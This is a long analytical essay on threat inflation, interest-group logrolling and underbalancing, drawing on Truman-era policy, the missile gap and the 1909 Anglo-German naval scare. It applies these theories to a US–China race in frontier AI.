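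Frontier AI needs far fewer workers than aircraft factories did, so strikes are less powerful. But ordinary people can withhold land and electricity through local permits and votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of data centres adds $10 a month to the power bills of 200,000 households and brings 300 permanent jobs. The households would pay an extra $24 million a year, while most of the gain would go to shareholders and customers elsewhere. Residents could vote against the data centres even if they were sure that China is a dangerous rival. American voters have already rejected data centres in local ballots, and Chinese officials worry about what AI will do to employment and social stability.

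Blum's loan suggests a way to find the reason for such a refusal. When he removed a specific risk, the lenders came back. If a company pays for its own power lines and generators and local opposition fades, residents were objecting to the cost. If they still refuse, they may distrust the company or the government behind it, and a better offer won't help much.

Job losses are harder to compensate, because nobody knows in advance who will lose their job. They also make people less likely to rally. A French worker in 1938 could see that a German victory would hurt him, whereas an office worker who expects AI to take her job may expect to lose it whichever country wins.

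Vulnerable leaders might underreact or overreact. A government that fears angry ratepayers may delay power lines until after an election, which would look like underreaction. One that depends on a booming stock market or on wealthy technology firms may be afraid to slow AI down even when its own experts advise doing so. An outside observer could easily mistake this for fear of the rival.

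## Overselling a threat to win support: the United States after 1947

French governments in the 1930s often put off asking for sacrifices that they feared the country would refuse. Leaders in that position can instead try to win support for such sacrifices through threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence shows. American policy in the early Cold War includes several well-documented examples.

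### Christensen's mechanism

*Useful Adversaries* (Christensen 1996) describes leaders who adopt an expensive long-term strategy to meet a shift in the balance of power, while the public sees no emergency. To win support for the strategy, the leaders play up or prolong a smaller conflict that people already feel strongly about. They may later want to end that conflict, but they have told the public that it is part of the larger struggle, and their opponents hold them to that claim.

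How much leaders have to oversell a threat depends on what Christensen calls "national political power", their ability to mobilise people and materials behind a security policy. When they have too little of it, in Rose's summary, they use popular but unnecessary policies in a secondary arena as cover for unpopular but necessary ones in the primary arena. National political power resembles Zakaria's state power, but depends more on persuasion and less on tax collection.

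The argument assumes that the main strategy was sound. In Rose's reading, the book shows far-sighted elites held back by "penny-pinching publics". But if the elites are wrong about the main danger, overselling removes the resistance that might have stopped them, and the country overreacts in both arenas.

### Truman and China

In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey. Christensen argues that this made Truman's officials suddenly aware of how far British power had declined and pushed them towards actively containing the Soviet Union. But voters had just elected a Congress that wanted lower taxes and less spending.

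Truman asked Congress for $400 million for Greece and Turkey, a modest sum, but justified it with a sweeping promise "to support free peoples who are resisting attempted subjugation". The Marshall Plan followed, providing about $13 billion to rebuild Western Europe.

The promise seemed to cover China too, where Mao's Communists were winning a civil war against the Nationalist government of Chiang Kai-shek. The administration had little hope of saving Chiang. According to Fordham's (1997) *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, nearly every American intelligence report on China after 1947 predicted or assumed his defeat. In February 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson compared Nationalist China to a collapsing house. But many members of Congress refused to save Europe from communism while abandoning China, and in 1948 Congress added about $400 million for China to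 the law that funded the Marshall Plan.

Truman also refused to recognise Mao's government, so he had no embassy in Beijing when American troops advanced through North Korea in the autumn of 1950. Chinese leaders sent a warning through the Indian ambassador, but officials in Washington discounted it, and China entered the war that October. Christensen uses Korea to show that a conflict leaders prolong for domestic reasons can escalate into a war they want to avoid. An embassy might not have prevented the war with China, since Mao had his own reasons to fight, including Truman's decision in June 1950 to put the American navy between the mainland and Taiwan.

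Scholars disagree about how much control Truman kept. The historian Richard Freeland traced the origins of McCarthyism, the hunt for supposed communists in American public life, to the campaign for Truman's policy. Rose notes that Christensen instead sees Truman as using and controlling an anticommunism that already existed. The aid to Chiang suggests that Truman had only partial control, because the administration ended up funding a government that its own analysts expected to fall.

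### Mao and the Taiwan Strait

Mao needed hundreds of millions of people to work harder for little reward, though he didn't need their votes. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise within a few years by moving peasants into communes and having them make steel as well as grow food. On 23 August his artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island a few miles off the mainland that Chiang's forces still held. The shelling set off a crisis with the United States. Christensen argues that Mao extended the conflict to win support for the Great Leap, which Mao saw as a way of strengthening China in a changing balance of power. The timing fits, since party leaders endorsed the communes at a meeting that same month, where Mao told them that international tension could help China produce more steel and grain.

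The 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis suggests that authoritarian leaders oversell threats too, though Mao also had motives unrelated to steel production. He wanted to test how far the United States would go for Taiwan, and he was quarrelling with Moscow over a proposed joint submarine fleet. Christensen's later book, which Xia (2012) introduces in *ISSF Roundtable 3-11*, uses the crisis to argue instead that a divided alliance is harder to deter or contain.

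Dictators are probably less bound by their own claims about a threat. Mao scaled down the shelling in October with no opposition party to accuse him of weakness. But nobody could safely challenge the Great Leap, which the crisis had helped him win support for, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people.

### NSC-68

Officials can also oversell a threat to their own government. On 30 September 1949, a week after announcing that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, Truman approved cutting the next year's military budget from about $15 billion to $13 billion. His chief economic adviser, Edwin Nourse, argued that large deficits were as great a risk as the diplomatic and military ones. Mao's victory that October did not change Truman's mind. It caused little alarm inside the administration because officials had long expected it.

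In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of national strategy, led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning. The resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, reached Truman on 7 April. *NSC 68* warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a devastating surprise atomic attack, and it called for a rapid military buildup. The historian George Herring, quoted in Dickinson College's *NSC-68* (2020), describes the report as a worst-case view of Soviet capabilities and intentions.

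NSC-68 was written to persuade. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the former under secretary of state Robert Lovett recommended "Hemingway sentences". Acheson later wrote that the purpose was to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that Truman could make a decision and officials would carry it out. The paper stayed secret until 1975, so its readers were mostly other officials.

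The minutes of the drafting meetings record some doubts. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950), the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer asked on 27 February whether the contrast between the two countries was really between "jet black and pure white". He also wondered if the Soviets were planting information to look stronger than they were, but two defence officials disagreed. On 10 March, according to the department's minutes, Nitze conceded that the draft tended to overestimate Russian strength and underestimate Russian weaknesses, and said his group was redrafting the chapter with this in mind.

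The drafters seem to have simplified and exaggerated a danger that they sincerely feared. Oppenheimer agreed that the United States had to do more, and thought war was the most probable future. Nitze told him that Soviet capabilities were greater than the public believed. He said that arming Western Europe with conventional weapons might cost $40 billion and would still produce only about 60 divisions against more than 200 Soviet ones.

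Fordham argues that neither the paper's rhetoric nor events abroad explain why Truman changed course. In his account, the advocates of higher spending won because they replaced or outmanoeuvred their opponents:

- Nourse resigned in November 1949, and his successor, Leon Keyserling, believed the economy could support much more defence spending.
- Nitze took over policy planning from George Kennan, who thought two or three Marine divisions would be enough for the military side of containment.
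- The State Department got Truman to move Frank Pace, the budget director who had proposed the cuts of 1949, to another job.
- Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence and a firm supporter of small budgets, saw the finished report only in late March. While he was in Europe the service chiefs and secretaries approved it, and he then had little choice but to sign.

### Korea and the defence budget

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Acheson later said that "Korea saved us", meaning the war won the support NSC-68 needed. Fordham thinks Truman had decided on some rearmament before the invasion. A White House adviser was preparing a major speech on the subject, and in May national health insurance was dropped from a list of urgent legislation, probably to make room for defence.

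Fordham's evidence doesn't show that Truman had accepted anything like the buildup that followed. In May he told budget officials that the programme was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think", and most of Congress wanted further cuts. The Council on Foreign Relations puts American spending for fiscal 1951 at $58 billion, but that figure probably includes money Congress authorised for later years. Fiscal years then ended on 30 June, so fiscal 1950 ended five days after the invasion. American budget records give these figures for national defence.

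| Fiscal year | Defence spending, $ billion | % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 9 | 4 |
| 1950 | 14 | 5 |
| 1951 | 24 | 7 |
| 1952 | 46 | 13 |
| 1953 | 53 | 14 |
| 1955 | 43 | 11 |
| 1960 | 48 | 9 |

U.S. defense spending almost quadrupled in three years. NSC-68 gave officials a plan and a justification, and the invasion of South Korea made it possible to fund the plan. Much of the money went to the Korean War, but in 1955, two years after the armistice, the budget was still three times its 1950 level. That year's budget therefore reflects the strategy in NSC-68 more than the wartime emergency.

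### Sputnik and the missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later a panel of experts, with Nitze as one of its main writers, warned President Dwight Eisenhower that American bombers would soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Eisenhower turned down most of the panel's proposals, but reporters soon learned what was in its secret report.

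Eisenhower's critics began to speak of a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy, then a senator, made it a theme of his presidential campaign. So did Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was also seeking the presidency, and the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote about it repeatedly. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, helped them by boasting about his missile factories. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no mass deployment, but he didn't want to reveal the flights. Chester Barnard, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, had pointed out the same problem while advising on NSC-68, when he said that people who knew the facts about the Soviet danger talked about it less than people who didn't.

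American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about the size of the Soviet ICBM force. The table uses 1960 projections from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the agencies' revised figures of September 1961. Each figure is the number of ICBMs ready on launchers or the number of launchers.

| Agency | 1960 projection for mid-1961 | 1960 projection for mid-1963 | September 1961 estimate of current force | September 1961 projection for mid-1963 |
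|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | about 50 | about 250 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

In the August 1960 estimate, which the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, analysts acknowledged that they could not positively identify a single operational missile launch site. The CIA (1961) explained that bombers were much easier to estimate because it had good information on how many the Soviet Union produced and which units flew them. For missiles, analysts had reasoned partly from what Soviet planners would probably want and from how the Soviet Union usually produced weapons. The head of Army intelligence objected to this method. Analysts had looked for missile bases and found none, and he thought ignoring this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

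The first American photographic satellites settled much of the dispute. By September 1961, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and had found five confirmed or possible bases. They assumed that a typical new base had eight launchers, so a force of 200 would have needed about 25 bases, of which they should have seen 12 or more. They cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and later evidence put the true number at about four.

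### Honest uncertainty and threat inflation

Every agency's projection was too high, including those of the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money and had no reason to help it. This points to honest error on a large scale. Analysts tend to estimate high when evidence is thin, because underestimating an enemy risks another Pearl Harbor while overestimating it only wastes money. The August 1960 estimate also included the agencies' disagreements, called projections for later years "highly tentative", and was replaced within about a year by one based on better evidence.

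Institutional interests still affected the estimates of Soviet missiles. Air Force leaders, who would run the American ICBMs, gave the highest figures in 1960, and their figures were still two to five times those of the other agencies after satellites had found so few bases. The clearest threat inflation, however, came from politicians and columnists who repeated the high projections without mentioning the doubts about them. It is less certain how much Kennedy knew, because historians disagree about how plainly officials told him in briefings during the 1960 campaign that the missile gap did not exist. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that some Americans who claim there is an AI race with China probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat deliberately.

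The missile gap doesn't neatly fit Christensen's mechanism, in which leaders oversell a threat to win support for their own strategy. Here the opposition played up the danger while the president played it down. Once Kennedy took office, his position was more like Truman's. His secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the administration had to explain this away while it went on building missiles. According to Gresham, a writer on military history, the Strategic Air Command had pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs. McNamara settled on 1,000. When White House advisers suggested that a much smaller force would do, he reportedly said that 950 was the fewest he could ask Congress for without getting murdered. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

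### What the alarm paid for

The reaction to Sputnik also led the United States to spend more on research and education. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over several years for student loans, graduate fellowships and science, mathematics and foreign language teaching. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later funded the computer network from which the internet grew. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from about $40 million to $134 million in a year.

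Congress had repeatedly failed to pass general federal aid for schools in the years before Sputnik, so a calmer debate would probably have produced less federal spending on education. That counts in favour of the alarm, although it doesn't make the missile estimates any more accurate. A physics teacher was useful whether the Soviet Union had 4 missiles or 400, while a large part of the missile force was worth its cost only if the threat was near the high end. When leaders don't know how big a danger is, they lose least by spending first on things that would be useful anyway.

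### Was the buildup excessive?

The strongest defence of the buildup is that the threat was real. North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. Before 1950 the United States had relied almost entirely on atomic bombs to protect Western Europe, and it was about to lose its advantage in them. In September 1961, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs but confirmed that the Soviet Union had between 250 and 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of targets in Europe.

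Leaders also had to order missiles years before they could count the other side's. In 1961, analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers in mid-1963 and thought it could add 100 to 150 a year from about then. At that rate it would have between 475 and 725 by mid-1967, so an American force of about 1,000 was not absurd as insurance. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the agency's estimates later in the 1960s were instead too low, because analysts failed to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970.

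Critics of NSC-68 can cite Kennan's objection, recorded in Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68*, that Stalin feared overextending himself. If Kennan was right, the drafters were wrong that the Soviet Union sought world domination. The year they considered most dangerous, 1954, passed without an attack, though the buildup may have prevented one.

The critics' case is stronger for the missiles. By September 1961 American leaders knew that the Soviet ICBM force was tiny. The analysts judged that it posed only a limited threat to American nuclear forces, and believed they would detect any major programme of new launch sites. The United States could have built a smaller force and kept its factories ready to expand production if satellites found new bases. Instead it built a large lead, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. Many historians think Khrushchev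 sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. Any part of the later Soviet buildup that the American missiles caused can't justify building those missiles.

Given what American leaders knew at the time, rearmament in 1950 looks more defensible than the missile programme after 1961. In 1950 they faced a war and had little reliable information about Soviet plans. By 1961 they had good evidence that the United States was ahead in missiles, but political commitments made during the alarm over a missile gap still seem to have influenced how many they bought.

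### Signs of overselling

People outside a government can't see its secret papers, but several signs of overselling were visible or partly visible at the time.

- Speakers state a worst case as fact. Kennedy and Alsop repeated projections that analysts had hedged heavily. It helps to ask for the low end of the range, and what evidence would reduce the estimate.
- The highest figures come from people who would gain from them. The Air Force had such an interest, but so did the Army and Navy in low figures, so an interest is a reason to check a claim and doesn't refute it.
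- Officials are calmer in private than in public. Outsiders usually learn this only years later, as with Nitze's remark about his own draft. A government's budget is a more immediate clue, since leaders who announce a grave danger and then cut spending on it, as Truman did in 1949, probably don't find it as urgent as they say.
- The estimate stays high after the evidence changes. The CIA cut its figure for the Soviet force in mid-1961 from 150 to between 10 and 25. The Air Force cut its own from 200 to about 50, and went on describing the Soviet missiles as a serious threat to American nuclear forces.

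## Interest-group coalitions: the German battle fleet and the 1909 naval scare

In Christensen's account, leaders exaggerate a danger to win support for a strategy they believe in. Organised groups can also spread alarm because they would profit from the response. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the American political scientist Jack Snyder uses such groups to explain why great powers so often adopt policies that make them less safe. One of his main examples is Germany before the First World War, whose new battle fleet set off a naval race with Britain and, in 1909, a panic in London.

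### How groups trade support

A steelmaker has a reason to lobby for a battleship because it gains a great deal, while each taxpayer loses so little that they hardly notice. But one industry seldom has enough votes to get its way, so it backs another group's demand in return for help with its own, a practice political scientists call logrolling.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country consists of ten equal groups. A fleet is worth 8 units to heavy industry and costs every group 1 unit, so the country loses 2 units overall. A tariff on imported grain does the same for landowners. Nine of the ten groups would reject either measure on its own. If industry and landowners back each other's measures and both pass, each gains 6 units, the other eight groups lose 2 units each, and the country loses 4. The country also ends up with two programmes, although each sponsor wanted only one.

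Coalition partners can hardly defend their policy as a private bargain, so they argue that national survival requires it. Snyder calls such arguments myths of empire. They include the claims that one gain or loss leads to more, that attacking is easier than defending, and that threats make other states give way. Together, these claims give a contradictory picture of the enemy as implacable but too weak or irresolute to respond. For example, German naval strategists argued that Britain would use its navy to strangle German trade, but would not seriously resist Germany building enough ships to prevent this.

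After years of repetition, the public and many leaders believe the arguments and find it hard to back down. The political scientist Robert Kelly (2012) summarises the theory in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, writing that none of the groups really wants a war, but their combined demands produce a more extreme ideology than any of them intended.

Snyder expects the problem to be worst in cartelised politics, where a few concentrated groups share power. Kelly traces cartelised politics to the timing of industrialisation. Germany and Japan industrialised late and quickly, with huge firms close to the state and the army. In early industrialisers such as Britain, power was spread among many more interests. In the Soviet Union, a dictator or a small leadership could overrule the groups. In the invented country, the package would lose a vote that counted all ten groups equally, and a ruler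 who cared about the national total would reject it.

Neither protection is complete, because a dictator can make mistakes without any lobby's help and democracies have myths of their own. *Imperial Temptations* (Snyder 2003) describes how Britain and France nearly fought in 1898 because both believed that a French outpost on the upper Nile could bring down the British Empire. Snyder thinks democracies are better at pulling back. Kelly finds Snyder's theory almost too complex and notes that Japan was its only non-Western case.

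### The bargain behind the German fleet

In 1879 Prussia's noble landowners and the heavy industry of the Ruhr joined to win high tariffs, an alliance known as the marriage of iron and rye. In the early 1890s Chancellor Leo von Caprivi lowered grain tariffs to open foreign markets to German manufacturers. The landowners formed the Agrarian League to resist him, and their campaign helped force him from office. In 1897 Johannes von Miquel, the Prussian finance minister, set out to reunite the two groups against the growing Social Democratic Party. That year Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the Naval Office.

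The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed a first navy law in 1898 and a second in 1900, which doubled the planned fleet to 38 battleships. The laws fixed the number of ships and the age at which the navy would replace them, so later parliaments could not easily cut the programme. They also promised steelmakers and shipbuilders steady orders through any slump. Solingen (2014), in *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, describes an exchange in which industry got a fleet and an expansive foreign policy, while landowners got tariffs and continued political dominance. Landowners had to wait until 1902 for the law that raised grain tariffs.

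Farm tariffs supplied about 47 percent of the central government's revenue, so they helped to pay for the ships. They spared the rich a direct tax on wealth, while workers paid more for bread. The Social Democrats, who won between a fifth and a third of the vote in these years, opposed both the tariffs and the foreign policy, but the Reichstag could not remove a government.

The Naval Office also campaigned for public support. It set up an information bureau in 1897 to recruit well-known professors, and the Navy League, which received money from the state and industry, began campaigning in 1898.

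The bargain between industry and landowners can't account for the votes by itself, because the Catholic Centre Party, which belonged to neither camp, provided the votes that passed both laws. This suggests that the government had to bargain much more widely. Many landowners also disliked the fleet, which drew workers and money to the cities, but this fits Snyder's theory, since a group that already wanted the fleet would not have needed a tariff in return.

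### How Britain became an opponent

Tirpitz did not expect to match the British navy. In a February 1900 draft, published in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"*, the Naval Office reasoned that Germany needed a fleet strong enough to threaten Britain's home fleet, so that Britain would avoid a battle that could leave its shores undefended. The first navy law would make the German battle fleet a third as strong as Britain's, and the second would make it two-thirds as strong. The Naval Office expected Britain to fall behind because it had many more old ships to replace and trouble recruiting sailors.

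This worked only if Britain stayed passive. Instead, Britain allied with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and brought battleships home from distant stations. In 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, whose uniform armament of heavy guns made existing battleships obsolete. Germany provoked a crisis over Morocco, partly to show the French that Britain would not support them, but Britain did.

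The German fleet was only part of the reason for these agreements. The Boer War had been expensive for Britain, and Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 made a settlement with Russia easier. But German leaders saw the agreements as encirclement, which seemed to confirm the arguments of the navy's supporters. The Reichstag enlarged the programme in 1906, 1908 and 1912.

### The scare of 1909

Britain first reacted by building fewer ships. Its Liberal government, which wanted to show other countries that a naval race was futile, laid down eight large armoured ships in three years while Germany laid down eleven. Campbell (2009), in *Financing the Royal Navy, 1905-1914*, considers these spending cuts a mistake that encouraged German ambitions.

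Then, in the autumn of 1908, the Admiralty learned that German yards were collecting material for battleships they were not due to start until April 1909. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, British officials had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts (battleships and battle cruisers of the new type) by the spring of 1912. They now forecast 17 and thought 21 possible.

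Some of their informants sold weapons. H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had warned since 1906 that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding. Captain Henry Jackson of the Admiralty noted that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The Admiralty put more trust in Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was now a senior manager at the arms maker Vickers. When a Danzig shipyard refused to admit him in early 1909, he walked out on the sea ice and saw workers starting to build a battleship. Vickers also stood to gain from a bigger British programme, but Dawson's report was accurate.

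In late March Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that two yards had been promised contracts months early. He said this had secured a better price, and that the Danzig yard had started work early to avoid laying off workers. Philip Dumas, the former British naval attaché in Berlin, later wrote that he had told London the same thing in August 1908, during a trade slump. So a favour to German shipyards, of the kind a coalition with industry would be expected to grant, looked in London like a secret attempt to overtake the British navy.

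The Admiralty was right about the contracts but expected the ships too early. It thought German yards could finish a large ship in little more than two years, when they still needed 36 to 40 months. Its informants had seen modern shipyards and gun factories, but officials knew little about late deliveries of armour plate or the German navy's habit of changing designs. By the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts. According to a question in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909), Berlin had promised that it would not have 13 until the end of 1912, and the dates the ships entered service confirm this.

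Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, told Parliament in March 1909 that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building warships, and The Spectator (1909) called the government's forecasts confused and tentative. McKenna wanted at least six new ships. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill offered four, and the heads of the navy threatened to resign. The opposition took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The Cabinet agreed to order four ships, and four more if necessary. The government eventually ordered all eight, two more than McKenna's minimum.

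In July McKenna confirmed that the second four ships would be built. By then he was stressing the new Italian and Austrian programmes and the danger of falling behind over ten or fifteen years (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*). He said Germany's lead in ships begun did not give "the faintest ground for alarm" in 1909.

### Overreaction or insurance

Seligmann finds no reason to think the Admiralty was insincere. The prime minister had appointed McKenna to hold spending down, and in 1913 internal navy papers still treated the early contracts as fact. Seligmann thinks naval leaders put the worst interpretation on sound reports, probably out of prudence, because Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships early.

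Before the 1909 orders, Britain had twelve dreadnoughts built or under construction. The table shows the lead it could expect in the spring of 1912 if four or eight more were finished on time.

| German dreadnoughts, spring 1912 | British lead with four new ships | British lead with eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (actual) | 6 | 10 |
| 13 (published timetable) | 3 | 7 |
| 17 (forecast) | −1 | 3 |
| 21 (worst case) | −5 | −1 |

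The second four ships mattered mainly if the forecast of 17 was right. They cost roughly £8 million over several years, compared with a navy budget of £40.6 million for 1910–11 alone. Suppose losing control of the North Sea would have cost Britain £1 billion, a figure invented for illustration. The ships were then worth buying if they lowered the chance of that loss by more than 0.8 percentage points.

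Britain also had time to wait, since its yards built faster than Germany's. The Cabinet used some of that time by making the second four ships conditional. The critics' best argument is that in July, after Tirpitz had explained the early contracts, Britain could have ordered only the gun mountings, which took longest to make, and decided on the hulls later. But its haste did little harm. Germany was already committed to four large ships a year until 1911, and the 1912 law added only three battleships over several years. Given what officials knew in 1909, the eight ships look like reasonable insurance against an overestimated danger. The public panic, with its talk of invasion and starvation, was much harder to justify.

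### Who would pay

Both countries fought over taxes in 1909. In Britain, Lloyd George needed money for battleships and old-age pensions, and proposed higher income tax and death duties, an extra tax on the largest incomes and new taxes on land. The opposition wanted the ships without the taxes. Arthur Lee, one of its naval spokesmen, told the Commons that wanting ships did not oblige his party to support "wild cat schemes for raising the money". The House of Lords, which landowners dominated, rejected the budget in November. The government stayed in office after an election in January 1910, and the budget passed that April.

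In Berlin, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow proposed extending the inheritance tax, partly to pay for the navy. The Conservatives, the landowners' party, helped defeat the proposal, and Bülow resigned. The Reichstag instead raised taxes on sales and financial transactions, which spared large landowners.

Germany's economy was about as large as Britain's by then, but its central government could draw on much less of it. The federal states kept the taxes on income and property, leaving Berlin with customs duties, indirect taxes and loans. Germany also had to pay for a large army because it bordered both France and Russia, while Britain had a small army and could spend far more on ships. The historian Niall Ferguson (1994) blames Prussian Conservatives and defenders of the states' rights for the limit on Berlin's revenue. He suggests that higher German military spending might have made war less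 likely in 1914, because Germany would not have seemed to be in military decline.

The landowners helped to start an expensive race and then refused to fund it, which complicates Snyder's theory. Such a coalition can make a government overreact at first and then leave it too poor to compete.

### Leaders' own beliefs and the pursuit of status

Germany may have built the fleet less because of coalitions than because its leaders wanted a strong navy. Wilhelm had loved warships since childhood, and many educated Germans thought a great power ought to have a great navy. In February 1896, a year before Miquel's coalition, Tirpitz argued in a letter, published as *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, that Germany's value as an ally often depended on its navy.

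The campaign for the navy also found people who already agreed with it. An officer from the information bureau visited the economist Gustav Schmoller in July 1897, but Grimmer-Solem finds in *Imperialist Socialism of the Chair* that nobody manipulated Schmoller, whose support for the fleet followed from his older views on trade and power. In a later chapter, *The High Seas Fleet and Power Politics*, Grimmer-Solem (2019) points to the Spanish-American War of 1898 and a dispute with the United States and Britain over Samoa, which showed Germans how little influence they had with a tiny navy.

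These accounts explain better than Snyder's why Germany's leaders wanted a fleet, but they are worse at explaining how the government financed it. A leader seeking status or security would have had no reason to protect landowners from an inheritance tax, or to let a slump affect the timing of a battleship. It is hardest to tell which explanation accounts for Germany's continued building after Britain had defeated Tirpitz's plan. Steel firms wanted the orders, but Tirpitz also stayed in office until 1916 and never gave up his theory. The coalition's influence was limited in any case, because from 1912 the government gave priority to the army as Russia recovered its strength.

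### Who profits from alarm about AI

Firms that build AI or make chips gain when a government believes a rival is close behind, and American firms lobby visibly. Armed services can use the same fear to argue for larger budgets. Regions want data centres and factories for the construction work and tax revenue, as Danzig wanted work for its shipyard. Chinese provinces also compete for AI projects.

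Jackson's request for an unprejudiced source is the right response to warnings from any of them. For AI, such a source might be a testing institute that sells no models, or an intelligence estimate that doesn't rely on company figures. Analysts also need to know the ordinary business reasons for a rival's behaviour. A Chinese firm that buys chips early because it expects prices to rise could easily look like part of a secret national programme.

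Bundling unrelated measures under one security argument is a reason for suspicion. If a bill combines subsidies for chip factories, tariffs, faster permits and military contracts, legislators can ask whether each part would help against the rival by itself, and whether supporters are willing to pay. An industry that calls a race a matter of national survival but opposes any tax or safety rule that would cost it money is behaving like the German landowners in 1909.

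Descriptions of the rival deserve the same attention. Someone who claims that China is determined to dominate the world through AI but would give up if the United States spent a little more is repeating the German strategists' mistake about Britain.

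## What the theory predicts for frontier AI

A government in an AI race may face several of these domestic pressures at once, as France did in the 1930s. Analysts can commit to a prediction about frontier AI before they know the result, but they first need rules for deciding which conditions hold and how to combine them.

### Schweller's five schemes

Schweller combines his four conditions into five causal schemes for underbalancing. A scheme is a chain that leads from trouble at home to a weak response abroad. The chains differ in which conditions fail and in what order, but the trouble reaches policy through the leaders, who either disagree about what to do or agree to do too little. In the cases he tests, the chains run roughly like this:

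- Class divisions produce weak governments and divided leaders, so policy is muddled. In interwar France, some leaders thought Hitler was bluffing, others thought only the threat of war would stop him, and others would have given up Eastern Europe to keep peace in the West.
- Leaders fear for stability at home and agree on half-measures, as in Britain in the mid-1930s.
- Leaders agree that a threat exists but split over the remedy, as in Britain a little later.
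- Factions among the leaders block arms spending because each fears it will strengthen the other, as in France before 1898.
- Divided states fail to respond to a smaller neighbour, which is then tempted to attack. Schweller's example is Paraguay, which went to war with Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s.

Brazil and Argentina allied only after Paraguay had invaded Argentina. In a review for E-International Relations, Luke Herrington writes that Schweller should have focused more on why those two states responded so slowly and less on Paraguay's ambitions.

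All five schemes lead to too little balancing, so they can't predict that a government will race hard, waste money on overlapping programmes or deliberately slow down.

### Combining the conditions

The table adds those other results. Consensus has three values because leaders can agree to accelerate AI, agree to restrain it, or disagree. Cohesion is low if either elite or social cohesion is low. Capacity includes the ability to raise money and to make companies obey.

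| Leaders' position | Extractive capacity | Cohesion | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to accelerate | High | High | Sustained acceleration |
| Agree to accelerate | High | Low | Costly duplication, as agencies or regions run rival programmes |
| Agree to accelerate | Low | Either | Announcements without delivery |
| Disagree | High | High | Costly duplication, as each camp gets money for its own remedy |
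| Disagree | High | Low | Costly duplication, with reversals when another faction takes over |
| Disagree | Low | Either | Announcements without delivery |
| Agree to restrain | High | High | Restraint |
| Agree to restrain | High | Low | Partial restraint, which some companies or regions evade |
| Agree to restrain | Low | Either | Announcements of restraint without delivery |

Regime vulnerability mainly affects when a state acts. A government that could soon lose power will postpone any measure that would reduce its support, whether a new power line or a limit on popular technology companies.

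Sustained acceleration may be the right response or an overreaction, depending on the size of the threat and the added risk of an accident, neither of which is in the table. How leaders came to agree also matters. If officials oversold the danger, or industries traded favours to get a programme passed, the government will seem united and capable while it does too much.

Private companies would build data centres even without government policy, which makes the results harder to interpret. An analyst therefore has to compare what the state adds, such as public money, land, electricity, contracts and orders, with what it promised.

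Each prediction could turn out wrong in a recognisable way:

- A united and capable government lets its own AI effort stall for two budget years while its rival stays close. This would count against sustained acceleration.
- A government with low capacity meets most of its AI targets on time. This would count against announcements without delivery.
- A government with feuding agencies merges their overlapping programmes, or a cohesive one pays for the same work twice just as often. Either would count against costly duplication. Funding several competing laboratories on purpose is not duplication in this sense, because competition may produce better models.
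- Leaders who agree that AI is the greater danger, and who could stop their companies, speed up anyway. This would count against restraint.

### When restraint is likely

Schweller's definition of underbalancing also covers leaders who hold back because they fear their own AI programme. Their spending might look much like that of a government paralysed by factional disputes, but unlike that government, they would also limit their own companies, pay for safety testing and seek a deal with the rival.

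Restraint of this kind requires leaders to agree that losing control of AI is a greater danger than coming second. A leader can think AI is dangerous and still conclude that the rival's AI would be worse. If leaders revise their views in jumps, agreement is more likely to spread after an accident than after a report.

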